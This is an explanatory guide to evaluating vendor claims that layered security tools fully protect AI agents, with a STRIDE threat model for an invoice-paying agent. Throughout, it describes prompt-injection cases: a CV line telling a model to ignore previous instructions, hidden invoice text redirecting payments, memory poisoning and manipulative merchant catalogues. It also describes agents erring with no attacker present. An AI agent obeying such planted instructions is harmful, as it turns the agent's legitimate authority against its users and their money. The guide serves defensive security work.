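# How to judge claims that layered security tools fully protect AI agents

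## What layered agent security is and what a coverage claim asserts

Layered agent security means protecting an AI agent with several security controls, so that if an attack gets past one, another may still stop it. Security engineers call the general idea defence in depth, and it is much older than AI. Companies now sell many of these controls as products, and some present a set of them as complete protection. This is a coverage claim, a statement that one or more products deal with a stated set of threats. Judging such a claim takes some knowledge of how agents work, how attackers hijack them and where each kind of product sits.

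### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email, databases or payment systems, to carry out a task. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes security guidance) defines agents more broadly, as any intelligent software that perceives its environment, reasons about it and acts autonomously towards specific objectives. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the most capable agents can reliably carry out long sequences of actions, remember information between sessions and work with other agents.

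*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 research papers, describes an agent's operation as a loop. The model receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch reference documents and reason about a plan. Then it produces a tool call, which specifies one action and its arguments, such as "send email" with an address and a message. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the loop starts again.

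The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page the agent reads are all added to one running sequence of text. Labels mark where each part begins, but nothing forces the model to treat the parts differently. Prompt injection exploits this weakness to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the instructions to the agent, which is direct prompt injection, or plant them in content the agent reads, which is indirect prompt injection.

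In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may obey, even though the candidate only sent in a document and never had access to the recruiter's system. If the recruiter also gives the model a calendar and a mailbox, a hidden instruction could make it send out invitations or forward other people's applications. David C advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

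The article's title refers to an older attack, in which text from a web form ran as a database command. Engineers solved that problem with queries that keep data and commands separate. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next fragment of text and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. In August 2026, OWASP ranked prompt injection first on its list of top risks for language-model applications for the third time running, although recorded incidents are relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

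### What each kind of product can inspect and stop

A point tool is a security product that does one job. It becomes a layer when someone deploys it around an agent. Safeguards that come with the agent's platform are also layers. The stack is all the layers around one agent, in the order they run. Some layers are rule layers, which apply fixed patterns or permissions without using a language model. Others are LLM judges, which are language models that read a proposed action or text and decide whether to allow it.

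An **input filter** scans prompts and fetched documents before the model processes them, and an **output filter** scans the model's answer before the user gets it. Red Hat, a software company, distinguishes both from runtime guardrails, which enforce rules while the model is using a tool. An input filter could catch the hidden line in the CV if it scans the text extracted from the file and the wording resembles something it can detect. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

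**MCP gateways** sit between an agent and the servers that offer its tools, and inspect tool calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If the gateway has no route to a tool, the agent cannot call that tool through it, but commands that the agent runs directly on its own machine bypass the gateway. Products also differ in how much of the traffic they check. Indirect injections arrive in tool outputs, yet Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners* (2026) reports that agentgateway, an open-source gateway, began inspecting those outputs by default only with its release of 27 October 2026. Gateways can also have security flaws of their own. The same directory warns that in versions 0.21.0 to 0.42.1 of Docker's MCP gateway, a malicious label on a software package could run code on the host machine.

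**Permission brokers** control identities and credentials. Examples in Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026) include Aembit, which keeps passwords and keys out of the agent and issues short-lived credentials, and BeyondTrust, whose product can require human approval before a high-risk step. A broker can keep the recruiter's agent out of the payroll system. Blocking an unwanted interview invitation is much harder, because the agent has permission to send invitations and uses that same permission whether the recruiter or the hidden text prompted it. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable".

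**Runtime monitors** follow behaviour over time. Agent Security Index's *AI agent runtime security platforms in 2026* (2026) describes the job of most such platforms as finding a company's agents, watching what they do and blocking unsafe actions. Some look at sequences of actions. In October 2026, for example, Cisco released a rule language for detecting multi-step attacks in the records of an agent's actions. A monitor like this would flag forty invitations sent in a minute, but probably not a single invitation sent to the wrong candidate.

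**Sandboxes** confine the agent's process so that the operating system blocks forbidden actions, regardless of which instructions the model is following. Red Hat describes one, OpenShell, that can let one program reach a website while blocking another. It can also restrict file access in a way that even the machine's administrator account cannot loosen for the running process. This is strong protection against an agent that tries to read a secret key from disk, but it doesn't stop harmful messages sent through a channel the sandbox permits.

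**Audit logs** record what happened. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging each tool's name and arguments, the identity behind the call, the resource it affected and whether a human approved it, all in storage that the agent cannot alter. Investigators need these records and monitors can use them, but a log alone does not stop an attack, so OWASP recommends combining monitoring with controls that prevent attacks and others that respond to them.

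**Red-team services** attack the agent to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Garak, an open-source scanner, has more than 120 probes for injections, data leaks and similar faults. The findings help repair other layers, but a scanner that runs before deployment does not block a live attack.

A vendor's diagram can show more layers than can currently stop an attack. Red Hat's six-layer stack of May 2026 counts red teaming as a layer, though red teaming looks for weaknesses and doesn't block attacks. Another layer consists of OpenShell, which at that date was still planned for a future release.

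### The market

The Agent Security Index is an online directory that takes its facts from vendors' sites, code repositories and other public sources. It describes itself as independent and vendor-neutral. According to the disclosure on pages such as *Agentmetry*, it may earn money from labelled featured listings, newsletter sponsorships and affiliate links, but payment never changes its rankings or editorial content. By mid-November 2026, it had not tested any product in a laboratory. It is therefore a good source for finding out which products are on sale and who owns them, but it provides no evidence of how well they work.

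On 24 October 2026, Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) counted 83 tools in six categories. By 20 November the directory's front page, Agent Security Index (2026), showed 102.

| Category in the directory | 24 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection firewalls and guardrails | 16 | 17 |
| Agent identity and authorization | 15 | 16 |
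| MCP gateways and scanners | 14 | 17 |
| AI red teaming and evaluations | 14 | 16 |
| Agent runtime security and posture | 12 | 23 |
| Agent audit and observability | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 83 | 102 |

Sandboxes have no category of their own, and the directory lists OpenShell under runtime security. Runtime platforms account for 11 of the 19 additional listings. Some of this growth surely comes from the directory's compilers adding products that already existed.

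In October, 23 of the 83 listings recorded an acquisition, completed or announced, and 14 of those records dated from 2026. Lakera Guard, a well-known filter, is now sold as Check Point AI Guardrails. The developers of LLM Guard, an open-source filter, archived it in July 2026 and no longer maintain it. Anyone who chose their security layers in the spring may now be relying on one that nobody updates, which is one reason to tie a coverage claim to named versions and a date.

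### The case for several layers

Layering makes sense because no single control is enough, and experts recommend using several. David C, writing for the NCSC, advises developers to limit by design what the system can do, to make injections less likely to succeed, and to monitor for suspicious activity. He gives the most weight to safeguards that contain no language model, because these hold even when an injection succeeds. The article endorses the rule that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent would then have no access to privileged tools while reading email from strangers.

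Experiments suggest that one control is not enough. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, from text filters to monitors that check actions as they happen, and none provided trustworthy protection while keeping the agent useful and quick to respond. Text filters needed little computation but failed against more sophisticated attacks. Controls on execution could enforce strict limits, but some tripled the computation required, and others refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks.

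Layers can make up for each other's gaps because they act on different things. A filter may miss a reworded instruction to email the payroll file, but the attack still fails if the broker never gave the agent access to payroll. One layer can also slow an attack enough for another to catch it. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions with a model. A limit of one per minute stretches it to about a week, long enough for a monitor to raise an alarm and a person to respond. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so early failed tool calls can reveal them.

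None of this advice is a promise of complete protection. Red Hat, which sells a stack, says that layers reduce the chance that a single miss becomes a serious incident, and it tells customers to assume that their agent will be compromised. David C goes further and tells security teams that some risk from prompt injection will remain whatever product they buy. He also warns them about products on the market: "Beware any that claim they can 'stop' prompt injection".

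### Four measures

Suppose the recruiter tests an input filter on 100 CVs that contain hidden instructions, and the filter lets 10 of them through. Its **miss rate**, the share of harmful cases that one layer lets through, is 10%. The filter also flags 20 out of 1,000 harmless CVs, so its **false alarm rate**, the share of harmless cases that a layer or stack blocks or flags, is 2%.

The 10 missed CVs reach the model, which ignores the hidden instructions in six and follows them in four. The **attack success rate**, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal against the running agent, is therefore 4%. A vendor can quote either this figure or the miss rate, and the two are easy to confuse. The miss rate describes one layer on a particular set of test cases. The attack success rate describes the whole agent, including how readily its model follows planted instructions, so it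 can change if the recruiter switches models but keeps the same filter.

**Benign task completion** is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still finishes with its layers in place. If the recruiter sets 200 ordinary tasks and the agent finishes 180, the figure is 90%. Security figures mean little without it, because a stack that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Wang and colleagues found that many defences score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing what the agent reads from its surroundings, but do badly on realistic tasks, where the agent has to act on that information.

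### What "complete" assumes

Calling a stack complete assumes that every threat, whatever route it takes, must pass at least one layer that can recognise and stop it. It also assumes that the layers do not fail together, so that another layer catches whatever one misses.

The assumption about reach can fail with no attacker involved. Red Hat mentions an agent that deletes the wrong directory. An injection filter would find nothing, and a permission broker would allow the deletion if deleting files is part of the agent's job. Harm can also come in a form that the installed layers were not built to examine. A scan of the add-on marketplace for OpenClaw, an agent project, found 314 malicious add-ons from a single publisher. According to Red Hat, the harmful part was a plain sentence in a documentation file telling the agent to send data elsewhere. Adding a second malware scanner would not have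 helped, because the attack Red Hat describes contained no malicious code for a scanner to match.

The assumption about failing together is harder to check, because every layer can do well in its own test. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both, provided the second layer does no worse than usual on the attacks the first one missed. Even 1% falls short of full protection. A filter and an LLM judge may both depend on language models trained on much the same text, so an attack that one misses may well get past the other. Red Hat recommends using one model to review a tool's description and a different model to use the tool, on the grounds that fooling two models is harder than fooling one. The added difficulty depends on how much the two models' errors differ.

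## Turning a coverage claim into statements that can be tested

On 10 December 2025, a day after OWASP published a list of the top ten risks for AI agents, the security company Palo Alto Networks wrote that it "provides mitigation coverage across all 10 OWASP Agentic AI risks". The claim appears in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025), a blog post about Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform. Nobody can test the claim as written. It is arguably true if the platform slightly reduces one form of each risk, but a customer could easily read it as a promise to stop all ten.

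Six questions break such a claim into statements that a test could prove wrong:

1. Which list does the vendor measure against, and which edition of it?
2. Does the vendor count categories of risk, techniques, specific attacks or whole attack paths?
3. What does the product do in each case: identify, recommend, detect, alert or block?
4. Which agents and channels does it reach, and with which settings?
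5. What can the attacker do, and what does the attacker know?
6. What are the miss rate and the false alarm rate, and on which test cases?

Other vendors make similar claims. Palo Alto Networks is a useful example because it has published enough about its platform for an outsider to answer several of the questions.

### The list and the unit of counting

The company clearly identifies its list as OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, whose risks are labeled ASI01 to ASI10. The edition matters because OWASP publishes several overlapping lists, and scores on different lists cannot be compared.

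The coverage claim is about categories, which are broad. In the recruiter's system, "agent goal hijack" is a category, hiding instructions in a document is a technique, and a line of white text in one particular PDF is a specific attack. The attack path runs from that line through the agent that reads the CV to the interview invitation it sends. A tester can run the specific attack or the whole path and observe the result. Testing a technique requires someone to choose a sample of attacks, and testing a category requires them to choose a sample of techniques as well.

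A vendor that counts categories can claim to cover a whole category with a single defence. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a penetration tester's review of OWASP's older list for web applications, notes that half of the categories now cover more than 30 types of weakness each. OWASP discouraged claims of full coverage of the 2021 version of that list "because it's simply untrue". No tool can fully detect or prevent some of the risks, such as insecure design, so OWASP refers tool vendors to a separate standard designed to be verifiable. The same objection seems to apply to agents, because one of the ten agentic risks is that people trust an agent too much, and no scanner can check that completely.

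Red Hat describes its stack by what each layer does, which makes some of its statements easy to check. For example, it says that when SELinux, a Linux security mechanism, is enforcing its rules, the kernel stops a compromised agent from reading the system's password file. Anyone who runs the stack can try to read that file from the agent's process and see whether the kernel blocks the attempt.

Palo Alto Networks' December post is much less specific. Its table describes defences against four of the ten risks, which the company calls representative examples, and the text briefly mentions a fifth, goal hijack. It has nothing specific on the other five. The company covered the missing risks in January 2026 in its *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, which has a page on each.

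### What the product does about each risk

The verbs in the two documents show how much "mitigation" can vary.

| Risk | Blog post, December 2025 | Guide, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Inspect fetched documents and tool descriptions | Scan inputs, tool traffic and fetched documents to detect manipulation |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Enforce least privilege, authorise high-impact actions, monitor use | Restrict each agent to authorised tools; "helps intervene" when calls contain threats |
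| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Identify excessive permissions, recommend fewer, trace actions | Enforce permission boundaries; "helps to block" attempts to override an agent's identity |
| ASI04 Supply chain | Keep an inventory, validate components, block untrusted sources | Keep an inventory, scan tool descriptions, detect unauthorised servers |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Not mentioned | Evaluate outputs before execution to "help detect" unsafe behaviour |
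| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Detect and block manipulation, block malicious instructions | Inspect fetched documents, "helping identify and mitigate" poisoned content |
| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Not mentioned | Scan tool descriptions, require particular encryption protocols |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | Not mentioned | Limit plans, detect and block unsafe outputs |
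| ASI09 Exploitation of human trust | Not mentioned | Filter manipulative instructions, prevent data leaks |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Not mentioned | Restrict actions, detect malicious code and contact with attackers' servers |

The company's example of identity and privilege abuse is a customer-support agent that reuses an administrator's token from an earlier job to open restricted personnel records. According to the December table, the platform would identify the excessive permission, recommend a narrower one and record what the agent did. None of these actions blocks the agent, so it still opens the records if no administrator has acted on the recommendation. Elsewhere in the same post, the company says that its monitoring "helps detect and prevent" this risk.

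The January guide makes a stronger claim about this risk, saying that the platform enforces permission boundaries. Its claim about memory poisoning is weaker, changing from "block" in December to "helping identify and mitigate" in January. The differences may come from a change of writer, or the two documents may describe different features. A buyer can't tell which from outside the company and should ask which wording it will put in writing.

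"Helps" is the hardest verb to test, because even a filter that stops one attack in a thousand helps. David C advises looking for vendors who understand how their products reduce prompt injection. The January guide is more useful here than the December post because it names a mechanism for every risk. In the guide, Palo Alto Networks also concedes that "eliminating risk is unrealistic for autonomous systems", so by the company's own account, covering all ten risks means reducing them.

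Naming the mechanisms also exposes gaps. For communication between agents, the guide recommends checking messages for risky instructions. But the product features listed under that advice are a scan of tool descriptions, a requirement for particular encryption protocols, and a view of how agents interact and what permissions they have. Encryption prevents outsiders from altering a message in transit, but it doesn't stop a compromised agent from sending a harmful instruction over an encrypted connection.

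### Agents, channels and settings

According to the December post, the product discovers agents in purchased software, custom-built systems and third-party environments, but the post names no agent platforms. The product's release notes, Palo Alto Networks' *AI Runtime Security*, list Microsoft Copilot Studio, AWS Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and VoiceFlow, along with custom workflows. They also state that since September 2025 the product has scanned the descriptions, inputs and outputs of MCP tools.

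Some of this protection depends on settings. Customers must turn on malicious code detection, and they can set it to block or allow the code. The same setting controls detection of injected commands, a risk close to what OWASP calls unexpected code execution. A company could therefore own the product, count the risk as covered and still let every injected command through.

The product can only scan what it receives. In Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS AI Runtime API*, the customer's own application sends each prompt or response to the scanner. One request can hold up to 2 MB if the application waits for the result, or 5 MB if the result comes back later. The recruiter might test this with a 3 MB CV that has a hidden instruction near the end. The application could reject the file, split it or pass it to the agent unscanned. If it uses the 5 MB option, the agent has to wait for the result,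 or it may act before the warning arrives.

Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agent Discovery Limitations*, which describes the first phase of the discovery feature, states that on Microsoft's Azure cloud the feature shows how agents are set up but not what they do while running. It also states that on Amazon's cloud the feature can attribute one agent version's activity to other versions that share the same model, tools or knowledge bases, so an investigator who relied on it could blame the wrong version.

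The date of a claim also matters, because the claim of December 2025 would describe a different product if it were repeated in August 2026. When the company launched version 3.0 of the platform in March 2026, its AI Agent Gateway was still in limited preview, according to Help Net Security's *Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS 3.0 closes visibility gaps in autonomous AI systems*. An AI gateway became generally available on 16 July. Palo Alto Networks says in *Announcing the General Availability of Prisma AIRS AI Gateway* (2026) that this gateway sits directly in the path of traffic to models, MCP tool calls and messages between agents, and that it inspects every prompt and response. This may close part of the gap in the January guide.

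### The attacker and the error rates

The December post describes attacks in short stories, such as one in which someone tricks an invoice-processing agent into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider, but it does not define the attacker. A filter may do well against people who copy known injections from the internet but badly against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defences and adjusts to them. The result also depends on whether the attacker can only email the agent or can publish a tool that the agent installs, and on whether the attacker gets one attempt or a thousand. Cascading failures may involve no attacker, because one agent's mistake can spread to others.

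None of the company's documents described here gives a miss rate or a false alarm rate for any of the ten risks. The July announcement reports 68 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in a month, routing delays of under a millisecond and 99.999% availability. These figures show that the gateway is fast and rarely down, but a gateway could achieve all three without detecting any injections.

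When a vendor does quote a rate, the number of test cases matters. With only 100 harmful CVs in the recruiter's test, the filter's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%, and that range only applies to attacks like the ones in the sample. False alarms also add up quickly on a busy agent. At a rate of 2%, 5,000 harmless emails a day would lead to 100 false alarms.

The documents support a narrower statement than the one in the blog post. By January 2026, Palo Alto Networks could point to at least one relevant feature for each of the ten risks. The company says some of those features can block an attack, but how often they succeed is unknown.

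### How Microsoft and Sunglasses describe their coverage

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (April 2026) makes a similar claim. It calls the open-source toolkit the first "to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks" and names a mechanism for each, such as signed plugins for supply-chain risks and a kill switch for rogue agents. For goal hijack, the mechanism is a classifier that assesses intent.

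Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, although this is one of the main ways to hijack an agent's goal. This is compatible with the coverage claim if "address" means limiting what a hijacked agent can do. The toolkit checks each action against a policy, so it can stop the agent from deleting files where the policy forbids it. But it does not check what permitted actions can do in combination. If the policy allows an agent to read the customer database and to post on Slack, the agent can post the customer list in a public channel.

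Settings can also undo the protection. If a developer forgets to load any policy files, the toolkit allows every action while its dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode that refuses anything the policy does not explicitly allow. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* has a longer mapping of the risks. Microsoft labels it an internal self-assessment, and it lists eleven risks, ASI01 to ASI11, while the April announcement lists ten.

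Sunglasses sells a scanner that checks content before an agent takes it in, but does not claim that it covers every risk. Its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* lists six risks as covered, one as partly covered and three as gaps: communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. The company explains each gap. Rogue agents, for example, reveal themselves through their behaviour over time, which a content scanner does not monitor. The company also suggests other companies' products for two of the gaps.

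This is far more useful to a buyer than a claim of ten out of ten, but the same questions apply to the six covered risks. For identity and privilege abuse, Sunglasses detects "input-layer triggers", meaning suspicious text that might set off the abuse. The support agent with the leftover administrator's token may misuse it without any such text. For goal hijack, the OWASP definition that Sunglasses quotes includes forged messages from other agents, which the scanner does not yet check. It is also unclear whether the scanner inspects tool outputs today, because Sunglasses lists manipulated outputs as covered but tool-output inspection as planned work.

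The two companies seem to rate their own coverage by different standards. Both filter manipulative input to stop agents from exploiting human trust. Sunglasses calls its coverage of this risk partial because it cannot detect an agent that misleads people of its own accord. Palo Alto Networks, which also controls data leaks and privileges, includes the risk among the ten it counts as covered. Some of the difference between Sunglasses' six and Palo Alto Networks' ten may therefore come from Sunglasses rating itself more strictly.

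Microsoft reports more than 9,500 software tests, and Sunglasses reports 856 detection patterns. These figures are evidence of the work done, but neither Microsoft nor Sunglasses gives a miss rate with its claim, so readers can't tell how many attacks get past the products.

### A claim with stated limits

King, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services were much more careful in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (September 2026). They wanted to know whether the operating system's record of what programs do, such as opening files and connecting to servers, reveals attacks that the agent's own records miss. To find out, they recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent at work, many with a planted attack.

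The researchers compared their attacks with 25 OWASP categories, ten from the 2025 list for language-model applications and fifteen from an earlier document on agent threats. They count a category as represented if at least one of their attacks falls within it, which they describe as "a claim about presence rather than exhaustive coverage". Their attacks represent 11 of the categories and partly cover three. They give a reason for leaving each of the other 11 out of scope. For example, training data poisoning happens before the agent runs, and they tested no systems with several agents.

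With that definition, a reader can see how much the number depends on individual attacks. Two of the 11 categories, excessive agency and unexpected code execution, depend on a single type of attack, shell command injection. The total in the paper's abstract, 14 of 25, includes the three partial categories.

The count "11 of 25 categories" describes the attacks in the test set and does not measure how many a detector catches, so a vendor could cite it for a weak detector as well as a strong one. King and colleagues tested ten trained or prompted detectors and a standard set of rules. They scored each by the chance that it rates a random attack session as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Using operating-system records alone, the rules scored about 0.57 and the best detector 0.92. In this test, the trained detectors faced families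 of attack they had not seen in training.

The paper also describes the attackers and the setting. An attacker may tamper with a tool package, plant content that the agent reads, or be a user who disguises a harmful request as an ordinary task. The defender examines one completed session of one agent in its own container, so the results concern detection after the event. Agents built into code editors and desktop applications are outside the scope, so a company whose programmers use them would need other evidence.

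### A template for a testable claim

A vendor that can answer all six questions can put the answers into one sentence:

> [Product, version and settings] [verb] [attacks from a named list or test set] that reach [agent] through [channel] from [attacker]. In a test on [date], it missed [number] of [number] harmful cases and wrongly flagged [number] of [number] harmless ones.

For the recruiter's filter, with an invented version number, date and attacker, the sentence might be:

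> Version 3.1 of the input filter, in blocking mode, blocks the hidden instructions in the recruiter's test set when they reach the CV-scoring agent in PDF files of up to 2 MB. The claim applies to a candidate who has one attempt and does not know the filter's rules. In a test on 10 November 2026, the filter missed 10 of 100 harmful CVs and wrongly flagged 20 of 1,000 harmless ones.

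## Drawing up the agent's own threat model with STRIDE

A vendor can fill in that template honestly and still leave out the attack that would harm a particular customer most, because the vendor chose the test cases without seeing the customer's agent. The customer needs to compare the claim with its own threat model, a written account of what it wants to protect, from whom, and how it could be harmed.

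Two companies can use the same technology and still need different threat models. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) studied the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google standard that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They sorted the possible set-ups into five architectures and listed 48 threats, not all of which apply to every architecture. The simplest architecture has no tool server, so nobody can attack through one. In another, the shopper's agent and the merchant's agent share a tool server, and whoever controls it can influence both sides of a sale. If a vendor had tested its product only on agents without a tool server, a customer with a shared one would learn very little from the results.

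### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a company uses an agent for the routine work of accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers' bills. The agent reads suppliers' emails and the attached invoices, and looks up each supplier in a database. It keeps notes in a memory that lasts between sessions, pays through a bank interface and sends email. The job is realistic. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agent functions that extract data from PDF invoices, check them against purchase orders and contracts, look for duplicates and execute payments.

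The company has put five layers around the agent: an input filter for emails and attachments; an MCP gateway with an allowlist of permitted tools; an LLM judge for proposed actions; a permission broker for the database, mailbox and bank; and software that monitors the logs.

Whoever draws up the threat model should ignore the layers at first, even if a vendor calls this stack complete. Starting from the layers makes it easy to list only the threats they stop.

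### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

The work begins with a list of assets, the things worth protecting. Here the company has to protect its money, suppliers' bank details and prices, the credentials for the bank and the mailbox, the agent's memory, and the records that explain each payment. It also has to protect its ability to pay on time, since an unpaid supplier may stop delivering. It helps to describe each loss specifically, because "a payment to the wrong account that the bank cannot reverse" is much easier to test for than "financial loss".

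The next step is to draw a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes its four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores and the data flows between them. For the accounts-payable agent, the external entities are the suppliers, the bank and the company that hosts the language model. The agent and each of the layers are processes. The supplier database, the memory and the logs are data stores. Real diagrams soon grow larger. One system analysed in the paper, which a small firm uses to process customers' emails and PDFs, has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

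The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, the lines where data passes between parties or components that the company trusts to different degrees. One runs between the suppliers and the agent, since anyone who knows the agent's email address can write to it. Others separate the agent from the bank, the model's host and the staff who give it instructions.

Memory also needs a boundary, which is easy to overlook because the company owns the memory. A note that the agent saved in March may contain a sentence from a stranger's email, and in April the agent will read that sentence as part of its own record. The supplier database has the same problem if suppliers can edit their own entries. For each store, the analyst should ask who can put text into it, as well as who owns it.

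The last part of the threat model is a list of who or what could cause harm. For this agent it includes strangers, dishonest suppliers, criminals who have taken over a real supplier's mailbox, employees, and the makers of the tools and software. Each entry should state what that party can do. A check on the sender's address may stop a stranger, but it won't stop someone writing from the supplier's real mailbox. Aviv and colleagues record access and knowledge separately, because knowing how a system works makes an attack easier for someone who already has access but isn't enough without it. The list also includes honest mistakes and the agent itself, which can cause harm without an attacker.

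### Twelve threats in six categories

With the diagram finished, the analyst needs a systematic way to look for threats. STRIDE is the best-known one. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg proposed it to Microsoft's product teams in April 1999, in an internal paper that stayed out of public view for over a decade, according to Shostack, in *20 Years of STRIDE*. The name is made of the initials of six categories, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, define roughly as follows:

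- **Spoofing** means passing as another person or system.
- **Tampering** means changing data without authorisation.
- **Repudiation** means being able to deny an action because nobody can prove it.
- **Information disclosure** means exposing information to people who should not see it.
- **Denial of service** means making a system unavailable.
- **Elevation of privilege** means gaining more authority than one should have.

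Microsoft later developed a procedure called "STRIDE per element", in which the analyst considers which categories could affect each element of the diagram. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) describes this as practical for people who are not security experts. Applied to the accounts-payable agent, it might produce the following table.

| No. | Category | Threat | Source of harm | Where it enters |
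|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Spoofing | An email that imitates a supplier's asks the agent to use a new bank account | Stranger | Incoming email |
| T2 | Spoofing | A tool server poses as the supplier database and returns false bank details | Tool maker | Tool connection |
| T3 | Tampering | Someone changes a supplier's account number in the database | Employee | Supplier database |
| T4 | Tampering | An email plants a false note in memory, such as "this supplier needs no purchase order" | Supplier or stranger | Memory |
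| T5 | Repudiation | The log shows a payment but not the document that led to it, so a supplier can deny having asked for it | Dishonest supplier | Logs |
| T6 | Repudiation | An employee approves a payment through a shared account and later denies it | Employee | Staff instructions |
| T7 | Information disclosure | The agent emails one supplier's prices to another that asks for them | Dishonest supplier | Outgoing email |
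| T8 | Information disclosure | The model's host keeps copies of confidential invoices | Model's host | Model connection |
| T9 | Denial of service | Thousands of junk invoices or huge PDFs delay the genuine ones | Stranger | Incoming email |
| T10 | Denial of service | Someone adds suspicious wording to an email thread so that the filter blocks a genuine invoice | Stranger | Input filter |
| T11 | Elevation of privilege | Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent pay into the attacker's account | Supplier or stranger | Incoming email |
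| T12 | Elevation of privilege | A clerk who may only view invoices gets the agent to pay one | Employee | Staff instructions |

Several of these are old threats in a new setting. Kohnfelder and Garg listed forged email as an example of spoofing. Hidden text in an invoice is newer. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, uses almost the same case, in which the text causes an assistant to replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's, and staff handle too many invoices to check every one.

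The categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* warns that they are not a rigorous classification, because someone who gains extra privileges may use them to tamper with data. The false note in memory could go under tampering or elevation of privilege, and the choice hardly matters as long as the note is in the table.

Detail matters more. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study of ordinary software, a team using STRIDE documented 27 threats, but 15 of the descriptions lacked necessary details, such as how an attack would happen. The table's short entries will have the same fault unless the company expands them. A fuller version of T11, which a tester could turn into a test case in an afternoon, would read: "A supplier with one unpaid invoice hides white text in the PDF, giving a different account number. The agent reads the text, enters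 that number and sends $30,000 to it."

### Where STRIDE fits agents badly

The hidden text in T11 is hard to classify. The sender may be a real supplier and nobody altered the file in transit, so an analyst looking for spoofing or tampering could easily miss it. Elevation of privilege is fairly close, since Kohnfelder and Garg's description of it includes running "untrusted data as native code". The match is inexact because an engineer can forbid a program to run data as code, but an accounts-payable agent has to act on some of what it reads.

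In an example from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), a finance coordinator emails an employee to say that an expense report is due today and suggests that the employee's assistant send back the attached form. The employee has told the assistant to handle such follow-ups, so the assistant should do what the email suggests. The paper pairs legitimate messages like this one with attack versions. A rule against following any instruction in an email would stop the attacks but also most of the useful work, because a line like "Please pay by Friday" is both a fact about an invoice and an instruction.

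STRIDE's six categories can cover such threats. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), an existing list of 38 threats to MCP systems maps entirely onto them, even though STRIDE was not designed for attacks that influence a model's reasoning. But the categories don't prompt an analyst to think of these threats. The per-element procedure helps less than usual because, as the security-testing firm Bishop Fox points out in *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once.

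STRIDE is also weak on harm that stays within the agent's permissions. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A dishonest merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need a limit of up to $80. The agent drafts an authorisation with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who receives the money. The user sees no warning and approves it, and the merchant charges $80. Every signature is valid, and nobody has gained new access. In the accounts-payable example, a genuine supplier could add a plausible "handling surcharge" that the agent accepts and pays. This threat goes into the table as T13.

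In practice, analysts using STRIDE can also miss threats that come from mistakes. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that could harm a system, and one of their examples of tampering is data corrupted by faulty code. But most of their examples involve an attacker, so an analyst who works through them will probably think mainly of attackers. *TRACE* (2026) describes a run with no attacker, in which an employee asks an agent to check a $45,000 consulting invoice before payment. The agent looks up the company's payment procedure, finds the checks for invoices under $50,000 and concludes that they apply. *TRACE* identifies this lookup as the root cause of the failure that follows. T14 is the similar threat that the accounts-payable agent could follow an unsuitable procedure and pay a bill it should have held.

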